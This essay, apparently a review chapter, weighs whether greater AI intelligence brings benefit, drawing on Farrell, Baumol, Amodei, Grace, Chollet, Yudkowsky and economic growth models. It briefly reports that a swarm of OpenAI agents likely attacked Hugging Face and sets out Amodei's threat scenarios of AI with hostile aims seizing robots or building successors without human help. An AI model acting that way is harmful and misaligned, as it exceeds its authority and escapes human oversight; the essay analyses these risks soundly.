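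A price, an election result and a language model each compress a lot of information into something people can use, but they also leave a lot out, which can do harm. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. Language models tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. But Farrell and colleagues also suggest that several models with different perspectives could debate each other and find ideas that no single person would see.

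The paper doesn't predict that AI will be beneficial. According to the paper, earlier technologies of this kind changed societies "for good and ill", and other institutions had to limit the damage. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, while markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. Building these institutions took long, deliberate effort, and they worked to varying degrees and needed constant revision.

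Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this. That claim has held up less well. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, describes how a swarm of the company's AI agents likely carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Library catalogues and market prices cannot carry out attacks. The paper treats more agent-like systems as a separate question for the future, so its history of print and markets is still useful for thinking about how people use chatbots, but it no longer covers everything that AI companies build.

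### The record of benefit and harm

All these versions start from the benefits of human intelligence, and the gains of the last two centuries are enormous. James Riley's *Rising Life Expectancy* (2001) put average life expectancy worldwide at about 30 years in 1800 and 67 in 2000, and it has since passed 70. François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson's *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002) estimated that 84% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 24% in 1992. Recent World Bank estimates, which use a different poverty line, are around 10%. The evidence for 1820 is thin, but only a very large error would reverse the trend. The number of extremely poor people still grew from about 0.9 billion in 1820 to 1.3 billion in 1992, because the world's population grew fivefold.

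Knowledge clearly caused much of this. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston found that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People were living longer than those with the same income had a generation earlier. He attributed most of the difference to advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides.

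It's less clear that more intelligence caused the benefit. Like Grace's Alice and Bob, people in 1800 and in 2000 had much the same brains but lived in very different societies. (Scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, but better schooling and nutrition probably explain much of the rise.) So we can't infer from the record what would happen if intelligence itself increased. AI may well speed up the accumulation of knowledge, as an optimist could reply, but the benefit would then also depend on the laboratories, hospitals and governments that put knowledge to use.

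The same knowledge and organisation have also let people kill on a scale that earlier societies couldn't have managed. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that fertiliser made with this process feeds nearly half of humanity. During the First World War, the process also gave Germany nitrates for explosives after a British blockade cut off supplies from Chile. Haber directed the chlorine gas attack at Ypres in 1915.

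Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it. The Soviet Union had proposed that campaign in 1958. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, the country later stockpiled the virus by the ton.

These harms happened while intelligence was spread among many people, so spreading it isn't enough to prevent them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The American government directed them all towards one goal by paying them, dividing up the work and telling most of them very little.

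So far, the gains still look much larger than the harms. Even the Second World War, which killed perhaps 70 million people, only briefly interrupted the rise in life expectancy. But a world average doesn't show who was harmed, and many of the people whom better-armed states conquered or enslaved died before the gains came. It also leaves out disasters that nearly happened. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and even". If he was anywhere near right, the good record since then owes something to luck. An argument about what AI will do "on balance" has to count such risks.

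### From ability to benefit

In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also claims that the "socioeconomic value" of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. If both claims are true, value eventually outgrows any fixed power of the resources, such as their square or cube. Altman gives figures for the falling price of AI but none for this growth in value. Even if companies did earn that much from AI, the amount customers will pay for intelligence can differ from its effect on everyone else.

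Economists have studied this difference among humans. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, proposed that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people find rewarding. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. Some do this by inventing or producing things. Others turn to *rent seeking*, which means capturing existing wealth, for instance through bribes, royal monopolies or some kinds of lawsuit.

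In ancient Rome, respectable people made money from land, lending and political office. Cicero, who was known as an honest governor, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the annual income he thought would pay for a life of luxury. Freed slaves, who carried a stigma for life, handled most commerce. In imperial China, the greatest rewards went to men who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Rich merchants spent their money preparing their descendants for them.

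Medieval barons grew rich by fighting, and they were inventive about it. They replaced wooden castles with stone ones, and square towers with round ones that attackers couldn't bring down by digging under the corners. But a baron who used a clever new weapon to take his neighbour's castle did not make the country richer. Cistercian monks built many water mills, partly because exemptions from tolls and tithes let them keep more of the proceeds. The same monks also obstructed their neighbours' production by going to court to stop them from using animal-driven mills.

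Baumol admitted that his examples hardly "prove" that behaviour follows rewards, and he relied on other historians for the facts. He also chose the examples himself, so Barnett's complaint about hand-picked analogies applies to him too.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, turned the idea into a mathematical model and looked for evidence across countries. In the model, each generation takes over the best methods of the previous one:

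s(t) = s(t − 1) × A

Here s is the level of technology and A is the ability of the best entrepreneur in the previous generation. If that person has an ability of 1.05, technology improves by 5% per generation. Suppose this person becomes a tax collector instead, and the best remaining entrepreneur has an ability of 1.03. After 30 generations, technology will be at 2.4 times its starting level instead of 4.3 times. These numbers are illustrative, but a real example is the great chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whose main occupation was collecting taxes. Rent seeking also draws ordinary workers away from production and discourages producers by taking part of what they earn.

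In the model, the most able people go wherever they can apply their talent on the largest scale. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor's idea can reach every buyer of a product. Murphy and colleagues add that people prefer large markets and work that lets them keep most of what they earn. They think rent seeking has often been more attractive for these reasons.

To test the theory, they used the share of college students studying engineering as a rough measure of productive talent, and the share studying law as a measure of rent seeking. They compared these shares in 1970 with each country's economic growth per person from 1970 to 1985. The table shows how much annual growth changed, in percentage points, for every extra 10 percentage points of students in each subject. An asterisk marks results they considered statistically significant.

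| | All 91 countries | 55 countries with at least 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, allowing for income in 1960 | +0.54* | +1.25* |
| Law, allowing for income in 1960 | −0.31 | −0.65 |
| Engineering, also allowing for investment, schooling, government spending and revolutions | −0.10 | +0.54 |
| Law, with the same allowances | −0.24 | −0.78* |

Murphy and colleagues conclude that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth." Their table supports this less firmly than the wording suggests. Once they allowed for investment and the other factors, neither subject had a significant effect across all 91 countries. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to primary school, so engineering may simply be popular in countries that do many things well. Law enrollment is also a crude measure of rent seeking. The theory holds that clear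 property rights and patents encourage entrepreneurs, and countries need lawyers to enforce those rights.

The evidence for the theory is therefore modest. But its basic point, that work can pay well without benefiting society, needs much less evidence, and it is enough to show that greater ability does not guarantee greater benefit. More able people may produce better medicines or better-argued lawsuits, depending on what others will pay for.

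Lavoisier could not do chemistry while he was collecting taxes, but copies of one AI model can do both jobs at once if there is enough computing hardware. Losing the best minds to rent seeking would therefore matter less. Rent seeking could burden everyone else more, however, because it would cost so little. Baumol mentions two dam operators on the same river who sued each other repeatedly from the late thirteenth century until the early fifteenth, when one of them could no longer pay the court fees. The dispute might have lasted even longer if AI lawyers had made it almost free to pursue.

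### What each version still needs

The historical record best supports the hope that AI will make each person more capable, because better tools and education contributed to the gains since 1800. Baumol's point also applies directly, since people would still choose the goals. A defender of this version therefore has to show that production will pay better than rent seeking, that most people will have access, and that a few people with bad intentions can't do more damage than everyone else can prevent. They also have to assume that people remain in charge of the work. An AI that can do the work from a general instruction is closer to Altman's virtual coworker than to a tool.

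If AI adds new minds, the human record is a weaker guide. A person who joins a society usually needs food, safety and medicine like everyone else, and so has reasons to want them to improve. Defenders of this version of the argument have to show that the new minds will either share human goals or reliably obey people. If they obey, the outcome depends on who gives the orders, as it does with tools. If they have goals of their own, Baumol's remedy of changing the rewards may not work, because he was writing about people who want wealth, power and prestige. Even if the new minds produce great wealth, humans might not share in it.

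Those who see AI as a way of connecting people have to assume that it will continue to depend on people and serve them, and that people will keep producing work worth connecting. Farrell and colleagues point to an old conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side profits from paying the other less. A few companies own the largest models and can process nearly all available information, so they may be able to keep most of the gains. If writers and researchers then earn too little to continue, the models will have less new work to draw on.

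This version also requires institutions that limit the harm, and in the past these have often come late. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and set up its securities regulator in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. When Altman says that society will make mistakes but "learn and adapt quickly", he assumes the same sequence, in which the harm comes first and society still has enough time and working institutions to respond.

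## What one exceptional mind adds, and what millions would add

How much good or harm AI can do depends partly on what extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. Economists ask similar questions about workers and machines. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei introduces the "marginal returns to intelligence" with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. He wanted people to ask, for any task, how much being smarter would help, how soon, and what else would then slow the work.

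What a million geniuses would add may differ from what one would. Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines outstanding ability with huge numbers, so it helps to consider the two separately first.

### What makes up the country of geniuses

Amodei defines "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, by six properties:

- *Ability.* The model, which outdoes Nobel Prize winners, can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
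- *Means of acting.* It has everything a person working remotely would have, including text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.
- *Independence.* It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- *No body.* It exists only on computers, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through them, and might design its own.
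- *Numbers and speed.* The hardware that trained the model can also run its millions of fast copies.
- *Flexible teamwork.* The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with extra training for particular jobs.

The figure of 10 to 100 times human speed comes from the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. It measures how fast the copies read and write, not how soon they would finish a project, and Amodei says the physical world may slow them down. Real systems may also acquire some of these properties long before others.

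The political scientist Henry Farrell, who co-wrote the paper comparing AI models to print and markets, doubted that current methods could produce such workers. He took Amodei to be promising genius that companies could rent on demand, as they now rent computing power. He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but compared him to Renaissance magicians who hoped that a good enough imitation of life would tap the forces of the cosmos. He thought that language models match patterns and that making them larger wouldn't turn this into thought, although machines might become intelligent in some other way.

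Farrell was responding to the 2024 essay, and his doubts about what language models could do have since become less convincing. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, three years after it struggled with elementary school arithmetic. A proof is valid or invalid whoever found it, so it matters little here whether this is "true" intelligence. Farrell's other objection, that machine reasoning is brittle, matters more in practice. If a system fails unpredictably, somebody has to check its work, and a million copies could produce far more work than people could check.

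### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei thinks the effect of superior intelligence would vary by field and fall between two extremes. He rejects both the prediction that it would transform the world within seconds or days and the prediction that it would add very little because data and society already determine the pace of progress. He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves.

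| Limit | Amodei's example | What might ease it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Building a larger particle accelerator sooner |
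| Intrinsic complexity | In chaotic systems, small errors grow so fast that nobody can predict far ahead | Very little, in the general case |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments | A better system of trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The first limit means that faster thinking alone may not shorten research much. Suppose researchers on a ten-year medical project spend two years thinking and eight waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. If they thought a hundred times faster, the project would still take about eight years. To cut the waiting time, they would have to choose better experiments so that they needed fewer, and that takes better judgment as well as speed.

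Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Grace's example is the fork, which may already be 95% as good as it can be, so even a superhuman designer couldn't make one twice as useful. She expects much more room where thinking time is the main obstacle, or where people use clumsy methods. Calculators easily overtook human arithmetic, for example, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. She guesses that many important tasks have a lot of room left, but says nobody knows.

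### Ten times faster biology

Amodei applied his framework in most detail to biology, where he has worked as a researcher. Many biologists doubted that AI would help them much, because it can analyse data but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei answered that he was imagining a "virtual biologist", which would also design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new measurement methods.

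His argument starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most of the progress. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times faster with many more talented researchers, for four reasons:

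1. A tiny number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
2. Scientists could often have made them years earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
3. Many came from small, poorly funded projects, so money was not the main obstacle.
4. Most do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

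At ten times the usual rate, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that they could make a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too much would have to go right the first time. He expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than people think. Trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

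The reasons are plausible but weaker than they look. A scientist who succeeds once also gets more money, better students and more attention, so repeated success doesn't only reflect skill. The history of CRISPR is also less of a missed opportunity than Amodei suggests. In 2005, researchers noticed that some of the DNA in these bacterial sequences matched viral DNA. In 2007, an experiment confirmed that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 scientists showed that they could direct one of the proteins involved to cut a chosen piece of DNA. Smarter researchers might have shortened each of these steps, but the first also required DNA from more viruses than anyone had sequenced in the 1980s.

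### The same country as a threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's imagined national security adviser has five worries about the country's 50 million inhabitants. They might have hostile aims of their own. They might obey anyone, like mercenaries, and help terrorists. A dictator or a company might control them and use them to dominate the world. Even if they only traded peacefully, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. The new technology might also change the world too fast for societies to remain stable.

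Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amodei did not say which earlier threat he had in mind when he wrote of the gravest threat in a century. Amodei responded to the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by saying that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and build more. He added that people already do many things for others they have never met.

The limits in the first essay should also slow down a hostile country, because a weapons factory takes time to build, just as a clinical trial takes time to run. But laws and other human constraints would slow benefits more than harms. Amodei counts them as a limit because an aligned AI would respect them, but a hostile AI wouldn't, and neither would an obedient one working for a terrorist. An attacker wouldn't have to wait for volunteers and regulators, as someone developing a cure would, so the same population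 might be able to do harm sooner than good. The geniuses' motives, which Amodei warns could be almost anything, would therefore affect how fast they could act as well as what they would do.

Extra ability may also keep helping in conflict after it has stopped helping in other work. A fork only has to pick up food, but a military plan has to beat the enemy's plan, so being slightly better can always help. Grace points out that such contests may still leave nobody better off. If both sides in a trial have brilliant AI lawyers, the outcome may be much the same as before.

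### Von Neumann and the Manhattan Project

Grace doubts that a few superhuman minds could outdo a whole society. One of her examples is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intelligence amazed even other leading scientists. He joined the Manhattan Project, but this "did not reduce it to an afternoon". The project still took about a hundred thousand people several years. She concludes that if so many people together produce a new weapon, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to produce a better one. She argues that expecting this would confuse a person with a society and be "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

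In the Manhattan Project, von Neumann worked on the explosives that compressed the plutonium in one of the two types of bomb. But more than 90% of the project's money went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and better mathematics could not have made those materials overnight. A brilliant idea for a cheaper way to make them might have saved more time than any improvement to the bomb's design, so a genius's value also depended on which part of the project was holding up the rest.

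Grace also argues that intelligence gives people less power over others than we might expect. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone with an average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She thinks someone twice as smart as everyone else would be able to buy more of the technology that everyone shares, but wouldn't have technology twice as good.

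But income is a poor measure of what a mind contributes. An inventor may earn only a small part of what an invention is worth to everyone else, and many scientists give their discoveries away. Grace's argument is also limited to small numbers of AI systems that are only somewhat superhuman. She accepts that a large group of systems, more capable together than many people, might make great progress.

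### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the limits of genius

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and would take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that intelligence depends mostly on a person's surroundings, including upbringing, tools and culture. He expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve little more than a smart person does today, and thought any improvement in AI would have to come from civilisation as a whole.

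Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection was that human geniuses are too similar to other people to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. It couldn't have had complex new machinery either, because of how sexual reproduction works. If an ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will inherit all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to spread to the whole species or not develop at all.

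He asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but this doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. It's also easy to imagine that a mind with a much larger brain than von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could achieve enormous things that he could not. So the limits of human geniuses are weak evidence about the limits of machines.

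Yudkowsky also gave a real example of a machine surpassing what a civilisation had learned. People developed strategy for the board game Go over centuries, and no individual could have reinvented it alone. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero studied no human games and became far better than any human player after playing against itself for three days.

This seems a good answer to Chollet's claim that an individual mind can't go far beyond what its culture has taught it, though Go has simple, fixed rules, and a computer can play a game in moments and determine for certain who won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. A virtual biologist would have no perfect copy of a human body to experiment on. Yudkowsky would reply that people often wrongly assume that a mind that needs some experience must need a lot. That's true, but we still don't know how much a superhuman mind would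 need.

Yudkowsky and Chollet therefore disagree more about how quickly a better mind could learn from its surroundings or change them than about whether surroundings matter. Yudkowsky said at the start of his reply that he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making a full case for an intelligence explosion. He did not settle how much a better mind would achieve where experiments are slow.

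### Evidence on exceptional people

Economists have measured some of what exceptional people contribute. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

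Almost everyone at the Olympiad is exceptionally good at mathematics, so the benefits of talent don't seem to level off once someone is very good. But surroundings also mattered a great deal. Competitors from low-income countries later published about a third fewer papers than competitors from rich countries with the same scores. Chollet and Yudkowsky could each find support in these results. A high score reflects training and determination as well as ability. Mathematicians also rarely need laboratories or patients, so talent may count for less in other fields.

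People who benefit from a genius are often working on the same problems. To measure this, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) studied what happened when leading scientists died suddenly. Stars tend to choose good collaborators, so comparing scientists who work with stars to those who don't would be misleading. An unexpected death removes the star for reasons unrelated to the collaborators' abilities.

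The study covered 112 star life scientists, who had an average of 47 co-authors each. Azoulay and his colleagues compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star died, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. If all 47 were equally productive, this would be like losing the work of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own.

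The fall was larger when the co-author worked on similar topics to the star and when the star's work was more highly cited. It was no larger when the star had good connections to the main funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mostly lost a source of ideas rather than a powerful friend.

In a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at the fields of 452 stars who had died while still active in research. As before, a star's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published much more. Many of them came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

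The stars had seldom kept these newcomers out by controlling money or journals. Instead, the newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. So a brilliant scientist can help nearby colleagues but also discourage people who might have taken the field in a better direction. An exceptional mind's value to science therefore depends on how others respond to it, and we can't calculate what a million would add by multiplying the value of one. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics.

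### What a hundred times more researchers would add

Economists often describe the value of additional researchers with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). One version is

growth = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

*Growth* is the yearly percentage increase in A, the level of technology or stock of useful ideas. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. λ is lower when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as A increases.

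The table shows how many times faster growth would be at first if the number of researchers suddenly increased.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

With λ at 0.5, a hundred times more researchers would make growth ten times faster, since the square root of 100 is 10. This tenfold speedup matches Amodei's guess for biology, although he reached it differently. If λ is low, most of the additional minds would contribute little. Whether copies of one model would duplicate each other's work more than people do is a separate question.

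Thinking faster may work better than adding people, because a scientist who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate her own work. But experiments would still take just as long. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress in AI might speed up about fifty times. He thought that with the same researchers, computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most five times. So even Yudkowsky, who expects very high returns to intelligence, doesn't expect them to be proportional.

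The tenfold increase also wouldn't last if ideas become harder to find, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided technological growth by the amount of research behind it. US research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth hadn't increased, and each unit of research produced about a forty-first as much growth. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

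Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. If λ is 0.5, the same history implies a β of nearly 2. If λ is 0.5, β is 2 and technology normally improves by 1.5% a year, a sudden and permanent hundredfold increase in the number of researchers raises growth to 15%. The level of technology doubles in 10 years instead of 46, but by then growth has fallen to 3.75% because each new idea is harder to find. The next doubling takes 40 years. On these assumptions, the added researchers initially produce almost half a century of progress in a decade, a little less than Amodei predicted for biology.

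Whether AI would also find new ideas increasingly hard to discover depends on why people have. One explanation is that researchers made the easy discoveries first, which would hold back machines too. Another, which Chollet raised, is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that every newborn human has to start from nothing, whereas people could copy what an AI has learned. He blamed bureaucracy for much of the slowdown in science. If bureaucracy or learning is the main obstacle, β may be lower for AI than it has been for people. Bloom and colleagues measured the decline in research productivity but not how much each cause contributed, so their estimate may not apply to machines.

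### When AI works on AI

The country of geniuses could also use its intelligence to build better AI, so the number and ability of its researchers might grow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the returns on reinvesting intelligence in this way the key issue for Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

In the equation, let A now stand for the quality of AI technology, and suppose that improving it by 10% also increases the effective number of AI researchers by 10%. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates, with each 10% improvement taking less time than the last. If β is larger, progress slows down even though AI is improving itself. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy suggest a slowdown, since their β of 3.1 is well above their assumed λ of 1. For computer chips, their β is only about 0.2, which suggests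 acceleration. AI research may resemble chip research more than the economy as a whole, but the comparison assumes that a shortage of hardware doesn't hold back the new researchers.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because other things would limit what intelligence can do. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Both can be true, since AI could improve quickly while hospitals and factories continue at their usual pace, but the second claim gives less reason to think that the country of geniuses would stay at Nobel level for five or ten years.

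In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. The company's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

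AI can take over a large share of the work and still speed up the whole only modestly. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and did it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work, and more than half if people had to spend time checking it. The calculation leaves out better ideas, which could make some of the remaining work unnecessary. Amodei based his hopes for biology mainly on such ideas.

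## Whether machine ability fits on a human scale

Each member of Amodei's country of geniuses is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. For a machine, that could mean answering hard chemistry questions as well as a laureate, being able to make a discovery worth the prize, or being able to do everything a laureate can. We rarely need to separate these with people. Anyone who hires a laureate in chemistry assumes that she can also read a graph, remember last week's meeting and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, even though the prize committee didn't test for these abilities. Whether we can assume the same about a machine that answers exam questions as well as a laureate depends on why the assumption works for people.

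### Predicting a person's untested abilities

We can infer some of a person's untested abilities from their mental test scores because of *g*, the general factor in those scores that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between two human ability tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

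Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and a spatial test have a correlation of 0.5, and someone's vocabulary score is two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%. The best guess for her spatial score is one standard deviation above average, or about the top 16%, with a wide margin of error. If eleven tests all had this correlation with one another, the average of ten would predict the eleventh better, with a correlation of about 0.67. So *g* is useful for estimating untested abilities from tested ones, but the estimates are rough.

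Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it. The correlations could also arise without a single cause if different tests draw on overlapping skills, or if abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary.

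But *g* doesn't explain most of the abilities we take for granted in a laureate. It summarises how people differ, whereas nearly all healthy adults can recall yesterday's conversation or recognise a cup from behind. We expect these abilities from her because she is human, whatever her test scores.

### The general factor in AI models

AI models also have a general factor, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people. The tests were narrower than a human intelligence test because they omitted spatial ability, short-term memory and speed, but even the verbal parts of a standard human test have average correlations of only 0.55 to 0.60.

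Newer studies have similar results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and found that scores on 131 of the benchmarks rose with a model's overall ability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Some of those entries were the same model at different effort settings.

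Zhu also tested the inference directly by using scores on eleven benchmarks to predict scores on the other four, which covered professional and software-based work. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, though the simple average did better under a different family of statistical methods. So someone who knows a model's scores on most of a leaderboard can predict the rest better than they could for a person.

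This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. As Krakauer points out, developers also train on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac therefore left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has practised for the exam.

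Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor. Models do specialise to some extent, however. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with software but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

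None of these studies shows that a model's abilities are balanced the way a person's are. Suppose each new model is better than the last at both law and drawing, but even the best one draws like a four-year-old. The two scores would correlate almost perfectly across models, but you couldn't infer from a model's skill at law that it draws as well as a human lawyer.

Real models seem to share strengths and weaknesses in this way. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The systems differed in overall level but were strong and weak in much the same areas. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among their strongest abilities. Planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among their weakest. A one-year-old can keep track of hidden objects, so an employer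 would have no reason to test a chemist on it.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. It scores models in ten areas, worth ten points each, using adapted human tests. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models.

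| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a detail in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
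| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading fast, reacting fast | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person with these scores would be an excellent calculus tutor but would need constant care.

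Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such weaknesses with "capability contortions". For example, developers give a model a huge amount of text to consult during a conversation, which partly makes up for its inability to learn from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues think this fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A chemist may also rely on a notebook, but she still comes to understand her project better over the months.

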